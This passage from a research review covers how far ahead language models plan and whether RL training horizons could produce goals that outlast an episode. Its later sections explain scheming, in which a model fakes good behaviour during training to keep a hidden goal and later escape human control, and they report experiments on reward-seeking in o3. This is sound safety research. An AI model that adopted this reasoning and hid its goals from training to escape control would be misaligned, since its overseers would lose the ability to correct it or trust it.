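Other studies look for plans within a single piece of text. In the best-known example, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes (described in Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*). The model had to continue a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Before it wrote the first word of the second line, its activations represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. It normally ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation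 of "rabbit", it wrote a different line ending with "habit".

Nainani and colleagues turned this kind of evidence into a general test. Under this test, a model is planning for a later word if some internal feature promotes that word before the model reaches it. Suppressing the feature must also change the next token and at least one token in between, and remove the later word from the output. If the feature matters only immediately before the word appears, the model is improvising.

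They applied the test to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model than the leading ones. It completed the same couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but showed no sign of having planned the rhyme. On programming problems, it planned in some cases and improvised in others, sometimes switching from one token to the next. In one problem, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which requires the index 1 near the end of the line. A feature for "1" was active eight tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. When they suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

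The researchers also compared the instruction-tuned Gemma with its pretrained version on 60 problems chosen because the tuned model solved them. The pretrained model also solved the problems where the tuned model had improvised, but did worse on those where it had planned. The pretrained model still showed some planning, which suggests that tuning improved an ability that pretraining had already produced. But the problems that needed planning may have been harder, and choosing only problems that the tuned model solved favored that model in the comparison. The comparison also covers instruction tuning as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning or of a discount factor.

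These plans cover a few words. Wu and colleagues measured preparation for later tokens in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, and it was similarly small in scale. Neither result shows that a model is working towards an outcome many turns away.

### How far ahead internal plans reach

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information is shared between a model's activations before it starts writing and its activations at later steps. In models trained to produce sentences from an artificial grammar, this shared information fell quickly, so the early computation was mainly useful for predicting the next few tokens. In models trained to find paths through a graph, it stayed level or rose after the first step. The models were trained to predict tokens, without any reward or discount, so the training data alone can determine whether a model's internal horizon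 is short or long. Training a model to predict several tokens at once barely extended the horizon on the grammar task.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested how early a model's final answer can be predicted from its activations. They trained probes on 12 tasks, with up to 4,000 training problems and 500 test problems each. One task was to decide whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a sequence. The model worked through the sequence in writing, and a probe predicted the final answer after each count. The probe did no better than guessing until the last count, when its predicted probability of the right answer jumped above 90%. In another task, the model had to decide whether two points lay on the same loop, and the probe could predict the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

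On easier tasks, such as general knowledge questions, the probes could sometimes detect the answer near the beginning. Xu and colleagues interpret this early signal as a rough first impression. They conclude that models have a "myopic horizon", meaning that each internal state mostly supports the next step of reasoning.

One of the two models tested had learned these tasks through GRPO, which normally applies no discount. Its activations still did not reveal the answer until the final step, so a long horizon in the objective does not by itself produce an internal forecast of the outcome.

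But the probes may underestimate planning. Someone who counts coins to find out whether the total is odd doesn't know the answer until the end, but they do have a plan to count every coin. The model also had a reliable procedure for reaching the right answer in many steps. The experiment shows that it couldn't skip those steps, but it may still have had a plan to carry them out.

### Spending a budget before and after training

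Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, compared a model's behaviour before and after reinforcement learning. They generated random optimization problems, solved them, and had a language model turn each one into a task with tools. In one example, an agent managing equipment for a sports centre chooses each day which items to put on a shelf, paying for them from a budget that has to last the whole period. It must inspect an item to find out what it will earn on each day. A score of 0 corresponds to a simple default strategy and 1 to the best possible result with full information.

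The researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on three kinds of task: restocking a warehouse, planning delivery routes and negotiating deals. They used GRPO with one score at the end of each attempt, and ran 34 updates on 34,816 attempts in total. They don't state a discount factor, so γ was probably 1, as is usual with GRPO.

| Form of the problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Written out in full, mean of five kinds | 0.962 | 0.992 |
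| Interactive with all numbers given, mean of five kinds | 0.231 | 0.875 |
| Interactive with numbers hidden, mean of five kinds | 0.204 | 0.815 |
| Equipment budget only, numbers hidden | 0.117 | 0.843 |

Each kind of problem had 100 test environments, and training did not include the budget problem. The starting model could already solve nearly all of the tasks as written problems, but it did badly when it had to act on a solution over many turns, even when it was given all the numbers.

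In transcripts of one task with seven periods and a budget of 29 units, the starting model looked for the best combination in each period separately, spent 27 units in the first three, and scored 0. The trained model wrote that it needed to plan across all seven periods, calculated a single allocation for the whole task, and scored 1. The researchers present this pair of transcripts as an illustration, so it does not show how often either model behaved this way.

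Better planning sometimes meant less preparation. In another pair of transcripts, the agent paid to inspect options before choosing one. Both models found the best option early, but the starting model went on to inspect all 14, at a cost of 134, and scored 0. The trained model stopped after eight, at a cost of 27, and scored 0.799.

A further experiment varied the length of the budget task and trained a separate copy of the model for each size. Training raised the score from 0.432 to 0.843 with 6 items and 5 periods, and from 0.085 to 0.946 with 11 items and 11 periods. Only the starting model did much worse on longer tasks, but those tasks also had more items.

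The improvement also carried over to a simulated online business that runs for 365 days. Over five runs, the average final balance rose from 54,294 to 182,844. These runs each took between 1,147 and 1,825 turns, more than the 1,000 allowed in a training episode. Useful long-term behaviour can therefore extend beyond the horizon of the training objective, at least when measured in turns. The balance alone does not show how much of the gain came from planning rather than from better day-to-day decisions.

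Shen and colleagues also trained the same starting model on a second set of tasks, EnvScaler, with the same algorithm, treatment of delay and number of updates. Its final balance in the simulated business averaged 52,661, slightly below that of the untrained model. This comparison is the most informative one for the role of the discount, because the gap between the two trained models must come from either the content of the tasks or chance. Chance is hard to rule out with one training run on each set of tasks and five business runs per model.

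The researchers suggest that training mostly drew out abilities the model already had, because it changed the model's output probabilities only modestly, by a KL divergence of 0.089 per token. But over a 500-token response, that would add up to about 45, which is enough to make a previously rare plan common. The starting model had also evidently had some post-training, since it could follow instructions and use tools. The study therefore can't show how much of its initial short-sightedness came from pretraining.

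### Training agents to predict their own actions

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*, trained agents directly to look ahead. Their method, CoPE, adds a prediction task to GRPO. At each step of a successful attempt, the model must predict the action it took there and the next two, without seeing the environment's responses in between. After training, the agent makes no such predictions and acts one step at a time.

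| Benchmark | GRPO | CoPE |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks | 90.5% | 95.5% |
| ScienceWorld, simple experiments | 64.5% | 72.5% |
| WebShop, online shopping | 64.5% | 77.0% |
| AppWorld, everyday apps | 41.7% | 55.4% |

Part of this gain could have come from extra practice on successful attempts. To check this on ScienceWorld, the researchers trained a version that predicted only the current action. It beat GRPO by 2 points, compared with 8 for the full method. Predicting two steps ahead worked better than predicting one or four. The researchers attribute this to actions further ahead depending too much on observations the model hasn't yet seen.

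They also tested whether the policy had absorbed the forecasts by training a separate forecaster and using it to help choose among eight candidate actions at each step. The forecaster raised a GRPO model's success rate from 62.5% to 70.0% partway through training and from 69.0% to 72.0% at the end, but did not help the CoPE model. The GRPO model apparently lacked some useful information about its own later actions, even though its objective counted the final reward in full.

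On airline customer-service tasks, CoPE's success rate was 16.2%, compared with 26.2% for GRPO. Many of the successful attempts on these tasks were correct refusals, and the model learned to expect refusals even where it should have acted. These success rates don't measure how many steps ahead either model planned, and predicting one's own actions also differs from judging their consequences.

### An experiment that would separate the two sources

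None of these studies trains copies of one model at different discounts and then measures how far ahead each copy plans. Ma and colleagues came closest by training the same models at γ = 0.95 and γ = 1, but they measured success and the number of turns. A model that takes fewer turns may have planned less far ahead, or it may have planned just as far and stopped sooner.

A better experiment would vary the starting model and the discount independently. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a pretrained model on examples of far-sighted plans and another on short-sighted ones, keeping the length and writing style of the examples the same. They would then train both copies with the same reinforcement learning setup at several values of the per-turn discount γ.

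The training task would offer a choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 after a delay that varies between attempts. Every attempt would last 40 turns whichever option the model chose, so that discounting would not favor finishing early. A single reward at the end would not work, because when all attempts have the same length, every γ above 0 ranks the policies the same way.

The best policy waits for the larger reward if 3γᵈ is greater than 1, where d is the delay in turns. It waits up to 4 turns at γ = 0.8 and up to 21 at γ = 0.95. Suppose the short-sighted copy waits up to 8 turns before reinforcement learning and the far-sighted copy up to 30. The table shows the longest each copy would wait after reinforcement learning under two simple hypotheses.

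| Starting copy | γ | If the discount decides | If the starting model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 0.8 | 4 turns | 8 turns |
| Short-sighted | 0.95 | 21 turns | 8 turns |
| Far-sighted | 0.8 | 4 turns | 30 turns |
| Far-sighted | 0.95 | 21 turns | 30 turns |

Results in between would suggest that both matter, as the formula for training with a KL penalty predicts. Repeating the experiment with and without the penalty would test that formula. The learning algorithm would also have to assign credit across the full delay, for example by using observed returns instead of a critic's estimates. Otherwise, the model might wait only a short time because it never learned which choice had earned the reward.

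Even a clear effect of γ on this task would show only that the model had learned the task. To find out whether its general foresight had changed, the researchers would test every copy on unfamiliar tasks, such as the budget problems of Shen and colleagues, before and after training. They could measure how much of the budget a copy spends in the early periods compared with the best plan. Each test would have two versions, one without special instructions and one with an instruction to maximize the total over the whole task. If a copy trained at γ = 0.8 overspent only in the first version, training would have changed its habits but not its ability to plan. If it overspent in both, its ability to plan may have suffered.

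Each combination of starting copy and discount would need several training runs, because reinforcement learning results can vary between runs by as much as the effects being measured. Two starting copies, four discounts and five runs of each combination would make 40 runs, which is feasible with a small model. However, small models may plan less than large ones, as the rhyming results suggest, so a positive result would need to be repeated at a larger scale.

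## Arguments from the training horizon to lasting goals

Most developers train agents without a discount, so a reward at the end of a long task counts in full. Some safety researchers worry that this training could produce a model whose goals extend past the end of the task. A model with such a *beyond-episode goal* might behave well in training only because doing so would help it gain power later. Carlsmith (2023) calls this scheming in *Scheming AIs*.

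### Where an episode ends

Carlsmith separates two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is whatever unit developers find natural, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The *incentivized episode* starts with an action and covers the period in which the action's consequences can affect how training updates the model for taking it. Only the incentivized episode determines whether a goal counts as beyond-episode. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, no update can depend on anything after July 1, so the incentivized episode can last at most six months, though it is usually much shorter.

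The period over which selection acts can differ from the episode the learning algorithm uses. In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, outer selection favoured cooperation across rounds that the learning algorithm treated as separate. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, so several transcripts that feed into one score form a single episode. If a model then reviews its own work for a separate reward, the review is a new episode.

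The table applies the idea of an incentivized episode to a coding agent that works for 50 turns and gets one reward.

| Reward | γ per turn | Latest event that can affect the update | Weight of the reward at turn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests run at the end | 1 | The test run | 100% |
| Tests run at the end | 0.95 | The test run | 8% |
| Program checked a week after the last turn | 0.95 | The program's condition a week later | 8% |
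| Overseer predicts the program's usefulness next year | 1 | The overseer's prediction | 100% |

With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the test run still affects the update for the first turn, though less, so the incentivized episode isn't strictly shorter. Setting γ to 0 does shorten it, because each turn then gets credit only for its immediate reward.

The discount applies per turn, so the one-week wait doesn't reduce the reward. Carlsmith, however, measures episodes in calendar time. An effective horizon of 20 turns could cover a few minutes or several months, depending on how long the agent waits between turns.

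When the reward is based on the overseer's prediction, what happens next year doesn't affect it, so Carlsmith doesn't count next year as part of the episode. A goal about the program's usefulness next year would be a beyond-episode goal, even if the developers were deliberately trying to instil it.

### Why a goal might outlast its episode

Carlsmith gives the example of an agent rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. It could learn to want coins within ten minutes, or as many as possible over all time. The argument that longer training episodes make the second goal more likely has three steps.

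Carlsmith suggests that a model trained on long episodes would be more used to reasoning about distant consequences and better at predicting them, because long tasks require these skills. If the model's goals are not cleanly separate from its habits and patterns of attention, less about it might then have to change before it had a goal that extends beyond the episode.

Some evidence supports the claim about skills. The model that Shen and colleagues trained on long planning tasks also did better in a business simulation that took more turns than its training episodes allowed. But a good long-range planner can still have a goal that ends with the task. Carlsmith also suspects that a model trained to care about the next year would more readily care about the indefinite future than one trained to care about the next five minutes. He calls this intuition hazy and finds no clear justification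 for it.

An interest in distant outcomes could also spread without earning any reward itself. When Soubki and colleagues trained a simple policy with GRPO, traits that the reward ignored spread in this way. If far-sighted reasoning helps on long tasks, and concern for the distant future tends to come with it, training could reinforce both.

The second step is that training rarely distinguishes between the two coin goals. They lead to the same behaviour unless the agent can give up coins now to get more after the episode. Suppose one task in 1,000 offers this trade, and an agent that takes it loses 0.5 of its reward. The lasting goal then lowers the average reward by 0.0005. In the mixture model of Barzdukas and colleagues, where a smaller difference in return means slower change, removing the lasting goal would take 1,000 times as long as if every task offered the trade.

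Longer episodes could make such trades even rarer. The end of each episode is a point where training could penalize concern for what comes next. Thirty days of five-minute episodes contain 8,640 of these points, while a single 30-day episode contains one.

The third step is that a goal without a time limit may be simpler to learn. "Solve this maths problem" has no time limit, so if a model has five minutes to work on a problem, its goal might still be for someone to solve it after the five minutes are up. During training, a model may also measure time in tokens or clicks. Carlsmith points out that if it learns to finish within 100 clicks, it's unclear how much calendar time that would be once the model acts in the real world.

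However, a goal can be limited to the episode without mentioning time. For example, a model might want its answer to be honest and not care what the answer leads to. Simplicity also gives little reason to worry more about long episodes than short ones. Carlsmith doubts that "five minutes" is meaningfully simpler than "a month", and if goals without a time limit are easier to learn, they could arise from short episodes too. The case against long episodes therefore depends mainly on the skills models learn from them and on how rarely they test what the model cares about after the episode ends.

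A discount could limit the spillover if the model learned the discount but not the end of the episode. With a steady reward on every turn and γ = 0.95, the turns after turn 50 make up 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of the total discounted value, so the model's goals would still mostly concern the first 50 turns. At γ = 1, the total value of the later turns has no upper limit, so they could outweigh everything in the episode.

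This calculation assumes that the model adopts the training discount as its own preference, which it may have no reason to do. When episodes have equal length and the only reward comes at the end, the best behaviour is the same for every γ above 0.

### What works against lasting goals

Training penalizes a beyond-episode goal whenever pursuing it reduces reward within the episode. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a model has five minutes to solve a maths problem but spends them writing a letter that urges the world to solve it within the next century. The letter might be the best way to get the problem solved eventually, but the model gets no reward for it, so training makes such letters less likely. The same applies to month-long episodes, which also give no reward for anything that happens after they end.

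Developers can strengthen this pressure by adding tasks that offer the agent fewer coins now for more coins later, then penalizing it for accepting. If one task in ten offered the trade instead of one in 1,000, the average penalty per task would be 100 times as large. Carlsmith expects this to work best before the agent has *situational awareness*, meaning it understands how its developers train it. After that, it might turn down the trade to hide its goal.

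The penalty applies only to choices that reduce reward, so it wouldn't remove a lasting goal that never affects behaviour in training. Evolution has never selected people for the effects of their actions a trillion years from now, yet some people care about that future. This shows that a process can produce goals that extend beyond the effects it selects for, but not that such goals are likely. Many people who think carefully about their values still choose goals for the near future.

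Another objection is that a model may learn habits instead of a general goal. Carlsmith compares this to a bond trader whose rules of thumb work better than reasoning through every trade but would fail in another market. A model that earned its rewards through such habits might have no goal that could extend past the episode.

Varied tasks make it harder to succeed through habits alone, because the model has to get around new obstacles. A model could also form an explicit goal later, by reflecting on its impulses and deciding what to pursue. Redwood Research argues that even a small long-term goal could prevail in this process, because a model with a short-term goal, such as maximizing the current reward, has less reason to preserve that goal for the future. Carlsmith is less convinced, because people can do difficult work without systematic reflection, and AI models may be able to as well.

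A third objection is that developers can use short episodes or a discount to narrow what training rewards. Carlsmith thinks shorter tasks could reduce the risk of scheming. He also thinks models with short-term goals could do much of the research needed to make AI safe, such as finding bugs and running brief experiments.

Short episodes can also teach long-term goals. A company that wants a model to increase its profits over three years can't wait three years to score each attempt, so it might instead reward plans that look likely to be profitable. The model could learn to impress whoever judges the plans, or it could learn to pursue long-term profit itself. The judge may also be unable to tell whether a plan would harm people outside the company, so training might not favor a model that avoids such harm over one that pursues profit regardless.

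A discount makes no difference in this case, because the judgement arrives as soon as the model finishes its plan. MONA has the same limitation, because its overseer's forecasts could still lead a model to pursue distant results.

Redwood Research sees a different advantage in MONA. A model could want the highest return for its current action, or the highest reward for the whole episode. With one undiscounted reward at the end, both aims produce the same behaviour. MONA scores each action separately, so it favours the first aim, which may be safer because a model could hardly take over the world in a single action. However, the model might still coordinate across actions.

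Long episodes can be dangerous even if the model has no goal beyond the episode. A model that wants only the reward from a month-long episode could still benefit from seizing control of the reward process within that month. Redwood Research adds that the danger depends on how long the model thinks its episode is during deployment. A model that regards its whole deployment as one episode has far more time to carry out such a plan.

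### Scoring well for the sake of a later goal

Suppose an agent wants as many coins as possible over all time. It can take 10 coins during the episode, or take 6 during the episode and get 20 more afterward. The second option yields 26 coins in total, but training rewards only the coins collected during the episode, so it discourages that choice. A model with a beyond-episode goal could avoid this penalty by acting as if it didn't have one.

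Now suppose the agent understands this and expects training to remove its goal if it takes the 6 coins. If it takes the 10, it keeps its goal and has a 5% chance of later escaping human control and collecting 1,000 coins. Taking the 10 coins is now worth 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 60 coins on average, so the agent behaves like one that cares only about the current episode, and we can't tell the two apart by their reward.

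This result depends on the agent's chance of escape. If it were 1%, taking the 10 coins would be worth only 20 on average, and the agent would do better to take the 26. The break-even chance is 1.6%. Scheming also depends on several other conditions.

**The goal has to arise.** It could develop by chance, through the kind of spillover described above. Gradient descent could also create it by lengthening the time span of an existing goal until the model starts to seek reward for strategic reasons. But gradient descent works through small changes, each of which has to improve the reward. If the slightly longer time span still ends before any chance of escape, lengthening it doesn't improve the reward. Carlsmith compares this to making tiny changes in the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, to try to make him care about the distant future. This seems unlikely to work,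 but Carlsmith doesn't rule out the equivalent in a neural network, where intuitions about what small changes can achieve are unreliable.

**The argument works only if high scores protect the model's goal from change.** Training keeps changing the model's weights even when it scores well, so its goal might change too. If the model expects this, it has less reason to give up coins now for the sake of that goal.

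**Scheming must not reduce performance too much.** Carlsmith imagines an animal rights advocate who takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. The advocate would probably do the job worse than an equally able person who enjoys the work and doesn't care about the animals. A scheming model might have a similar disadvantage, and would also spend effort checking whether good behaviour still served its long-term goal.

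Redwood Research argues that training could erode this extra reasoning, because a check that never changes what the model does in training earns no reward. The model could then end up seeking reward for its own sake, having lost the long-term goal that first made reward useful.

In 2023, Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model somewhat above human level, trained with standard methods on varied, long tasks. This is his personal judgement about all these conditions together, so it doesn't show how much longer episodes add to the risk.

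### What reinforcement learning has instilled so far

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether reinforcement learning makes a model act on its beliefs about how it will be scored. It uses versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training.

The researchers made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of synthetic documents. In one set, the grader that scores the model's work rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership prefers finishing the task. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise. The table shows how often the copies broke it.

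| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test used 14 coding evaluations and harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions of o3 again sided with the grader over users or developers more often than earlier versions did. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little over the training run.

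These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning teaches only fixed habits, since the late version's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. They are much weaker evidence of lasting goals, because a model can get the grader's approval within the episode and may want nothing beyond it. Højmark and colleagues note that their measure doesn't distinguish between a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that wants it to protect some other goal.

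The effect may not appear in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. This was a smaller project, done during a training course.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a more general mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several reinforcement learning setups.

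In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. But variety doesn't necessarily favour a lasting goal over a short-term one, because both can apply to every task. "Get the highest reward in this episode" is as general as "gain power in the long run", and Redwood Research points out that a model with the second goal must also work out why reward is useful.

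Neither line of work provides evidence about the discount. Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one training run and different beliefs about the grader. Apollo Research's summary of its framework mentions no comparison of discounts or episode lengths. Carlsmith, Redwood Research, and Højmark and colleagues report no experiments that train models at different horizons and then test them for goals that extend beyond the episode.

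Researchers could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues for such a test. They could train copies of a model on the same coding tasks with different discounts or episode lengths, then use synthetic documents to teach each copy that a certain file format makes programs fail after a year, or that it makes them last longer. The documents could also teach every copy that no grader ever checks for this. If the copies trained at longer horizons changed their choice of format more in response, they would be giving more weight to what happens after the episode.

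Even then, a model might choose the durable format because it has learned that users want durable code, rather than because it has its own goal about the future. Researchers would need to repeat the test with outcomes that no user had asked for. Such testing can be broad. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied agents from over 100 training sequences in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.
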